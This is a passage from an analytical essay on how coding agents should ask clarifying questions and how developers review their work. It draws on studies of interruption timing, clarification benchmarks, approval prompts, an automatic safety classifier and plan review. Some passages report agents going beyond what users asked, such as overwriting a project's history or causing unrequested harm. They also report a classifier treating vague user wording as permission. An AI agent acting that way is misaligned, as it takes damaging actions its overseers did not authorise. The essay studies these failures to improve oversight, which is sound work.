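Now suppose the developer is busy, which lowers the value of asking by 20 points, to 50 + 10p. All three options are worth 55.6 at p = 0.56, and at any other p one of the alternatives is better than asking. There is no longer a range of p where asking is the best option, even though the agent is no more certain about the invoices than before.

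Asking the busy developer can again be the best choice when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a wrong change would corrupt live records and is worth −100 instead of 0. Acting is then worth 200p − 100, and asking is best for p between 0.56 and 0.79. If the developer isn't busy, the agent should ask unless it is at least 89% sure.

An agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic at every step. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, and LookOut let its users set them. A coding agent might similarly have a standing instruction to ask before changing any customer records but to choose file names without asking.

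### How the question reaches the person

A question disrupts a developer who is deep in a code review, but it might not ten minutes later. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of deciding when an interruption should arrive. Thirty-six people played a game in which they steered stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. During each 4.5-minute round, 80 small matching tasks also arrived, and each one hid the game while the player worked on it.

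| Method | In the experiment | For an agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching task appeared at once | A window opens over the developer's work |
| Negotiated | The screen flashed, and the player chose when to switch | A badge appears, and the developer opens it when ready |
| Mediated | The computer held tasks until few diplomats were falling | The harness waits for a moment that seems quiet |
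| Scheduled | The screen switched to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds | Questions arrive together, say on the hour |

Players saved the most diplomats with the negotiated method and the fewest with the scheduled one. With the immediate method, they finished the matching tasks soonest and left fewer undone than with the negotiated method, but they pressed the most wrong keys. McFarlane recommends the negotiated method unless small delays in handling the interruption are critical, in which case the immediate method is better.

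The poor result for schedules may not apply to developers. Except in the negotiated condition, players had to clear every waiting task before they could return to the game, and the diplomats kept falling in the meantime. A code review, by contrast, does not change while the developer answers five questions in a row. The experiment also left out idle time, which matters with agents, because nothing had to stop while a matching task waited.

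People disagreed about the methods too. Seventeen of the 36 liked negotiation best, but five ranked it last. Those who preferred a method also tended to save more diplomats with it, which is a reason to let developers choose. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* reports that people who disabled push notifications on their phones felt more productive but worried about not being responsive. A developer who mutes an agent may likewise keep checking whether it is stuck.

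The mediated method depends on how well the computer judges when to interrupt. McFarlane's program only counted the diplomats in the air. Horvitz and colleagues later built models that estimate the cost of interrupting someone from their computer activity, their calendar, and what a camera and microphone pick up. Such an estimate could replace the made-up cost of a question in the UTC example, though some employees would probably object to the camera.

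The time limit that Adamczyk and Bailey suggested for notifications is a form of bounded deferral, in which the system holds a message until a good moment or a deadline, whichever comes first. McFarlane's mediated condition had a similar safeguard, based on the number of waiting tasks instead of time. The computer presented a task immediately if at most one diplomat was in the air. If four or more were in the air, it held tasks until more than six were waiting.

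For a coding agent, the natural deadline for asking is when it runs out of work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the agent has twelve minutes of other conversions to do before it reaches the invoices, the harness can wait up to twelve minutes for a pause in the developer's work, then show the question even if no pause has come. In the example with the busy developer, asking immediately was never the best choice. But if the developer finishes the review within the twelve minutes, the penalty for asking returns to the usual 20 to 30 points, and asking is again the best choice between 0.33 and 0.78.

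### Do agents notice that something is missing?

The thresholds are useful only if p is accurate. Suppose an agent gives its guess about the invoices a 90% chance of being right, but guesses like it are right only 60% of the time. The agent goes ahead, which has an expected value of 60, when asking has an expected value of 76. Such errors are likely, since *Last Step Matters* found that an agent's stated confidence halfway through a run was a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

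Researchers have mostly tested the simpler question of whether agents ask when a request lacks important details. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model write a vague summary of each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Agents got either the full report or the summary, with a prompt that allowed or encouraged questions. The table shows how often the agents made each kind of mistake in their first three turns.

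| Model | Prompt | Failed to ask about a vague summary | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate encouragement | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Neutral | 31% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Strong encouragement | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 6% | 93% |
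| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement made most models ask more, but it made DeepSeek ask less. It usually didn't help models tell the two kinds of report apart, which only the Sonnet models did well.

Half of the reports in this test were vague. If only one in ten real requests lacked something essential, a larger share of the questions would be needless. Out of 100 requests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask questions on roughly 9 of the 10 incomplete ones and 22 of the other 90, so about 70% of its interruptions would be needless. For Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement, the share would be about 25%.

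These models are one to two years old, and newer ones may do better. But the test was also easy, because the summaries obviously lacked detail. The request to move all dates to UTC, however, looks complete, and an agent has no reason to doubt it until it reads the invoice code.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 300 sessions of simulated office work, with details missing from the request, to see when agents ask questions on their own. Although the prompt warned that critical information might be missing, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude halfway through.

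GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions. Every request had something missing, so that seems too few rather than too many, and Gulati and colleagues' label for the model, "over-clarifier", doesn't fit well. They also note that Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, and suggest that the quality of questions matters more than their number. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

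A system can also look for missing details without relying on the agent's confidence. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, which has the model write several programs for the same request and bases its questions on differences in how they behave. In the UTC job, if six of ten draft migrations converted the invoices and four left them alone, the request would clearly be ambiguous on that point. But drafts from one model can easily share a mistake. If all ten converted the invoices, the method would produce no question about them, even though all ten were wrong.

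ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, whereas agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* introduces a more selective method and tests it on programming problems with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method had the best F1 score of those compared for all four models. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, another coding harness. Designers can therefore improve how an agent chooses its questions without waiting for a better model.

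### What the answers are worth

When an agent does ask, the answers help a lot. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before it started writing the software, but none afterwards. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports and had one model write the questions and another fix the bug. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

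| Study | Who asked | No questions | With questions | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | A small model trained to ask | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |

The jump from 6% to 49% probably overstates how much asking questions would help in ordinary work. The tests in SWE-Clar call the finished software in a specific way and expect its output in a specific form. An agent that can't ask has to guess whichever of these details the task files leave out, and it can fail over a format that a real client would have changed in a minute. Many failures remained even when agents could ask, and the best of the nine models tested with questions, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67%.

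An agent may misunderstand an answer or fail to act on it. After the conversation, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on what the client wanted. When the initial request had hidden a requirement and the client had then fully explained it, agents still got it wrong 3% to 6% of the time. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, they answered correctly but wrote software that failed the matching test. So a developer who has told the agent about the invoices should still check them.

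Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *Asking What Matters*, the small model asked three questions per bug report and GPT-5 asked five, but their success rates were practically the same. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, the small model asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program that few users could check.

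Questions that users can't answer waste their time, but it is doubtful that such questions also harm the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that they do, because the success rate fell to 24.4% when the small model was trained without a reward for answerable questions. But in the same study, questions from GPT-5 nano scored about the same for answerability as those from that version, and the agent solved 29.6% of the tasks with them.

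An agent can avoid some needless questions by reading the code first. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this and asked four questions on average, while Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and needed six to learn about as much. Vague questions were also inefficient. When Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, the simulated user had no information to give. "Is there anything else I should know?" might not remind the developer about the invoices, but "The invoice code uses these date functions; should invoices change too?" almost certainly would.

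In all of these experiments, a language model simulated the user. It answered at once and had no work to resume, so the success rates reflect the benefit of asking questions but not the delay or the disruption to the user's work. Getting realistic numbers for the thresholds would require measuring all three in the same study, with real developers.

### How the value of an answer falls

Gulati and colleagues tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They removed one detail from each request and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run. They prevented the agent from asking questions, so its own choice of when to ask could not affect the results. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

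| Tasks and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Coding, source of input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| General tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal was almost useless by the middle of the run. One task asked for data suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models defaulted to JSON. When told at the 10% mark that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. When told at 50%, two of the three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

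Late answers still helped coding agents. The invoice rule is a constraint, and learning a constraint 10% of the way through the run raised success by 25 points, compared with 12 points at 90%. In all three coding rows of the table, even the latest answers were much better than none, although the abstract says that answers after the middle of the run are worse than none. Each coding row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the dips and rises between neighboring columns may be due to chance.

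Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail. Then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If 6 of the agent's first 20 actions rest on its guess about invoices, the answer keeps at most 70% of its original value. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo what it has already done. A coding agent usually can undo an edit, which may be why late answers kept so much of their value in the coding tasks. The limit also counts every action equally, though a single run of the migration can do more damage than fifty edits.

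The model suggests defining "early" by whether the agent has started work that depends on the answer, rather than by a percentage of the run. Reading files doesn't commit the agent to anything, and in Patel and colleagues' runs the agent typically made its first edit 60% of the way through, so a question at the 50% mark could still come before any dependent work. The agent should ask once it has read enough to know what to ask, but before it starts work based on a guess.

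In *SWE-Clar*, agents also did better when they asked all their questions before coding. For the two models tested, 30 and 29 tasks passed only when all the questions came first, while 7 and 3 passed only when questions could continue during coding. An agent that expects another chance to ask may put off questions it should have raised at the start. However, the client may not know everything at the start. In the original Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

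### Batching, carrying on and stating assumptions

Designers thus face three problems: the agent's confidence is unreliable, early questions may be unnecessary, and late questions waste work. Several techniques reduce these problems, though researchers have tested them less than they have tested asking questions.

Batching lets an agent ask several questions in one interruption. If a developer takes one minute to answer a question and five minutes to get back into their own work, five questions asked separately take 30 minutes, and the same five asked together take 10. The small model in *Asking What Matters* asked all its questions in one batch before the work began, and the agent closed three quarters of the gap between having no answers and having the full report. However, the first question in a batch has to wait for the last. A batch works best when the agent has finished reading and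 has not begun to edit, because waiting does little harm until then. If an urgent doubt comes up later, for example just before a migration, the agent should ask about it immediately instead of waiting for a batch.

Batching also changes which questions are worth asking. Once the developer has stopped to answer one question, answering a second takes only the extra minute. So a question that didn't justify its own interruption may be worth adding to the batch, as long as the agent keeps the list short enough for the developer to read properly.

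While it waits for an answer, the agent can carry on with work that the answer won't affect. In the UTC job, it could convert the login records and write tests for them, but it shouldn't change the shared date functions, since the invoice code calls them. It could also choose a design that suits either answer, such as giving those functions a time zone setting, so that only the setting depends on the developer's answer. In Gulati and colleagues' model, this keeps C(t) close to zero, so the answer loses little value however long it takes.

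An agent can't always easily tell which work is unaffected. An agent that didn't realize the invoice code uses the shared functions would consider them safe to change. One precaution is to search for everything that calls a piece of code before treating that code as independent of the question.

The agent can also state its assumption and proceed. It might write, "I'm assuming that invoices should move to UTC; the change is in a separate commit". The separate commit makes a wrong guess easy to undo. In the example, suppose the agent has only edited code, so that a wrong guess is worth 60 instead of 0. Acting is then worth 60 + 40p. It beats asking whenever p is above 0.33, and leaving the invoices alone is best when p is below 0.33. Asking is again never the best option, this time because a wrong guess loses so little.

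This technique is also the least sensitive to poor calibration. Suppose an agent is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time. If a wrong guess is worth 0, acting scores 16 points less than asking. If a wrong guess is worth 60, acting is worth 84 and asking 76, so the agent is right to act despite its overconfidence.

Stating an assumption protects the developer only if they read it. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, specialists mostly went along with whichever defensible option the agent favored, so a developer may well let a wrong assumption pass. The agent should therefore state its assumption about invoices where the developer will see it before the migration runs, not in the middle of a long progress report. Once the migration is about to run on the live database, a wrong guess would again be hard to undo, so the agent should wait for an answer.

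Sometimes the agent can do less and still be useful. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. Similarly, the coding agent could convert all the dates to UTC except those on invoices, and report that it has left those in local time. If the developer wants them in UTC too, converting them later is a small job, as long as the rest of the shop can handle both kinds of date until then.

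## What should the person review: actions, plans or results?

An agent that doesn't recognize that invoices are a special case won't ask about them, so the developer has to notice the problem in whatever the tool shows them. The tool might show a command waiting for approval, a plan, the agent's work as it happens, or thirty edited files at the end. Each design interrupts the developer at a different time and makes different mistakes visible.

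### Approving each action

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but the approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. The users' settings are better evidence of impatience. By June 2026, 62% had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows nearly anything.

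To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the prompts. The classifier behind auto mode judged the same commands. Some of the counts below were calculated by subtraction from the reported ones.

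| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their review could have helped most.

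The testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

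Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A developer might read more carefully when a command could delete their own customers' records. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this study. Its score means little without one, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every planted command. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

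Data from real use suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Anthropic used a model to check sessions that its safety systems had flagged for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The modes weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

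High stakes don't seem to be enough to make developers careful. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did. Developers who inspected diffs (displays of added and removed lines), however, reported more care with destructive commands and with changes to databases or production settings. The answers are self-reported, and we can't tell from the survey what causes these habits.

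### When the automatic check calls the person back

Auto mode returns to manual approval once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's article on the design, the classifier decides in up to two stages. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material in a second stage and reasons before deciding, which reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions.

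The rule for calling the developer back doesn't depend on what the developer is doing or how serious each block was. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms, so a session that reaches twenty blocks has probably hit some real limits. Three blocks in a row could more easily be a mistake, if the agent keeps trying variants of one harmless command that the classifier wrongly flags.

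The classifier also misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it allowed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), which doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

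A developer who asks an agent to convert all dates to UTC might likewise seem to have approved a migration of the live database. Even a perfect permission check wouldn't protect the invoices, because the request covered them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Editing a plan before the work starts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Some research systems also let the user rewrite the plan, which their designers call co-planning. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *Magentic-UI*, for work with websites, code and files. If a request is unclear, the system first asks the user to clarify it. It then writes a plan in ordinary language, often of only two steps, and assigns each step to a specialized agent, such as one that browses the web or writes code. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes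 in the chat or request a new plan, and no step runs until they accept the plan. If the plan stops working, the system drafts another and asks for approval again. It also asks before individual actions that seem hard to undo.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 GAIA tasks, with a language model simulating the user. The system solved 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% when the simulated user had notes on how to solve them. It asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the notes included a plan written by a person, and in 18% of the tasks the simulated user supplied the final answer because the system hadn't produced one. The experiment shows that a well-informed user can help the system solve many more tasks, but it doesn't separate the effect of plan review from that of other kinds of help.

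Twelve people then tried the system and gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), appears to report on the same sessions, since the tasks and several quotations match. It reports that people and the system together nevertheless got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong.

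In one task, the system had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money, and 10 of 12 answers were wrong. In the most common error, the system couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the affected users noticed. A user can't spot this mistake by reviewing a plan with the step "look up ticket prices", because it happens later, when the system carries out the step.

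Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, let people go back to the plan after the work has begun. Their system helps scientists with research questions inside a document:

1. The researcher highlights a question, and the agent proposes several plans to choose from.
2. The researcher edits the chosen plan and marks each step as the agent's or their own. The agent might search for papers, for example, and the researcher pick the important ones.
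3. The plan runs one step at a time or continuously, pausing at every step that belongs to the researcher.
4. The researcher can correct the result of one step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it.
5. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the system replaces them.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat) but equally useful (3.5 for both). With Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and spent 34% of the session just reading output, compared with 54% in the chat. In the lab, most of them gave every step to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading. Cocoa gave people more control, but the study didn't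 show that it improved their results.

The largest of these studies suggests that editing a plan can improve it or make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Involvement helped people repair faulty plans and errors in execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also took more mental effort. It didn't make people better at telling when to trust the agent, and He and colleagues think this is because a plausible plan can win people's trust even when it is wrong. The agent used GPT-3.5, so its plans were probably cruder than those of current agents, but better writing would also make a wrong plan more plausible.

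### Why do people reject plans more often than commands?

Plan review may benefit from coming at a breakpoint. The agent hasn't edited anything yet, so a change of direction wastes little work, and the developer wrote the request recently and probably still has it in mind. People may also pay attention to plans because agents rarely present them. Plans may be easier to judge too, because a developer can read one without working out what a long shell command would do to forty files.

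The 97% and 39% don't show which of these explanations is right, because plans and permission prompts differ in all three ways at once. A plan also gives the developer more to object to, since it involves many choices about a whole job, while most commands are routine. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision, whereas refusing a command blocks it. Counting rejections also doesn't show how well people catch mistakes, since they can turn down a good plan or accept a bad one.

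The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that seeing fewer prompts helps, but their poor start suggests that rarity alone doesn't make people careful. People may also find a plan easy to read and still judge it badly. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people check finished runs with three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable, and a plan shows little besides the process.

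The evidence on breakpoints is weakest because none of these studies varied when the person saw the plan. An experiment could show some developers a mistake, such as converting the invoices, in a plan and show others the same mistake in a command. It could also vary whether the mistake appears before the first edit or halfway through, and whether few or many requests came before it. The results could be measured by counting the mistakes caught and the needless objections.

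The plan's wording would matter too. "Update every module that uses the shared date functions" includes the invoices without mentioning them. "Convert orders, logins and invoices" would probably remind the developer of the exception.

### Taking over and handing back

A person can also watch the agent and step in only when it goes wrong. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that works this way. The agent highlights what it intends to click or type, gives its reason, and goes ahead if the user does nothing for five seconds. The user can instead pause the agent, do one or more steps by hand, and press a button to hand back control. The extension records what the user did, a language model tidies the record, and the agent reads it before continuing.

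| Who did the task | Tasks solved | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15% of the steps and intervened less than once per task. But there were just 27 tasks, so the difference between 89% and 95% amounts to one or two tasks. Three of the paper's authors also acted as the users, so they knew the tool and wanted it to work. With the weaker model, people solved fewer tasks than they did alone.

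Counting steps also leaves out the time users spend watching the agent. A user who has five seconds to object to each action must look at every one, including those they let pass. That is manageable for seven steps on a website, but in a coding run with 200 tool calls, the pauses alone could add up to 17 minutes. If the developer leaves the room, an approval prompt stops the agent, but CowPilot goes ahead with the action, so a database migration could start without anyone reviewing it.

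Handing control back to the agent is harder in code than on a website. The harness can show the agent which files the developer changed, but not why, and agents in the SWE-Touch experiment often handled such edits badly. The developer would supply the reason by adding a sentence such as "I restored local time in the invoice code; leave it that way". Some people, like the takeover group in CowCorpus, prefer not to hand control back at all. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to correct an earlier step and have the agent continue from there.

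### Working in steps or in one go

A developer can create regular review points by giving the agent one small part of the job at a time. The agent's turn ends when it finishes each part, so the developer can review finished work without interrupting the agent.

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues compared this with handing over the whole task in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025). They watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. Some developers pasted in the whole issue and asked for a solution. Others divided it into parts and moved to the next part when they were satisfied with the last.

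| | In one go | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 38% | 83% |
| Prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Requests for code that included the developer's own knowledge | 47% | 64% |

An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix. The difference is large, but the developers chose their own approach, and those who worked in steps also read the existing code by hand more often and told the agent more of what they knew. Either habit could explain part of their success. The type of issue may also matter, since developers solved only 38% of the bugs but 69% of the other issues, and the paper doesn't report how many of each they handled in steps. But one developer said they worked in steps when an issue involved several parts of the code, and if others did the same, the comparison understates the benefit of working in steps.

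A developer can work in steps and still describe the whole job at the start. In the UTC job, the developer could mention the invoices in the first message but ask for only the date functions before the first review. Agents in SWE-INTERACT did much worse when requirements arrived gradually, but they began with a deliberately vague request, so that result need not count against working in steps.

The developers in Kumar and colleagues' study rarely had to catch up, because they followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts and stopped it early for only 11%. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most participants had not used such a tool before. Someone who does other work while today's agents run for half an hour would have to find their place again at every review, so four extra prompts could take them far more time.

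### Reviewing the finished change

If the developer waits until the end to review the work, nothing interrupts the run, and one review covers all of it. Most objections come at this point, since users in SWE-chat pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. But by then, later work may depend on an early mistake. If the agent misread the request when it changed the date functions, the developer may find the same error in the invoice code, the reports and the tests.

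The amount of code is itself a problem for reviewers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. More than half had trouble with large changes, and about half had trouble spotting mistakes in code that looks plausible. *Position*, an essay by Wang, Yang and colleagues, reports that agents' successful fixes on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference fixes.

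Tests can do some of this work, but Wang and colleagues point out that tests written by the agent aren't independent evidence. An agent that assumes invoices should use UTC will write a test that checks for UTC, and the test will pass. The developer therefore has to check both the tests and the code against what they wanted.

Better summaries save some time, but in the one controlled test they didn't help people reject wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and links to the evidence, then had 12 new participants judge eight answers each, half with the new display and half with the old. Participants were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely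 from judging correct answers. With the new display, they took less time when they spotted an error (about 230 seconds, compared with 271) but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

The green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. Participants also tended to verify what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. A developer could likewise confirm that every converted date is correct without asking whether all of them should have been converted.

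Still, participants liked the list of assumptions, and in the study of the three summaries it helped some of them find errors. An assumption like "Invoices use UTC like all other dates" would be far easier to notice in a list of five than in thirty edited files. But the agent would first have to recognize that it had made an assumption, and difficulty recognizing assumptions also keeps it from asking about them.

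The table compares the designs. The last column lists the errors a careful reviewer could catch, which is often more than people catch in practice.

| What the person reviews | What it interrupts | How often | What the person must reconstruct | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every risky action | The agent, which waits, and the person's other work | Up to hundreds of times a day | Why the agent wants this action and what it would affect | Dangerous commands, but seldom a missing requirement |
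| Actions after the automatic check gives up | The agent at each block; the person only now and then | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | What the agent tried and why the check refused | Actions that go beyond the request |
| The plan | The agent, before its first edit | Once per job, and again if the plan changes | Little, if the plan follows soon after the request | A wrong approach, or a missing or unwanted step, but not mistakes made later |
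| Live work, with the option to take over | The person, who has to watch; the agent only when the person objects | Constantly for the person | Little while watching, but a lot after looking away | Visible wrong turns, before or soon after they happen |
| Each finished part | The person, between parts | Several times per job | The changes in that part | Mistakes that later parts would build on |
| The finished change | Nothing during the run | Once | All of the agent's decisions and assumptions | Anything visible in the code or its behavior, but too late to prevent irreversible effects |

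Most developers seem to want a mixture. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions are ambiguous. But adding reviews helps less if they all depend on the same person's memory. A developer who has forgotten about the invoices may approve the plan, the migration and the finished change, and each approval will make the next one seem safer.
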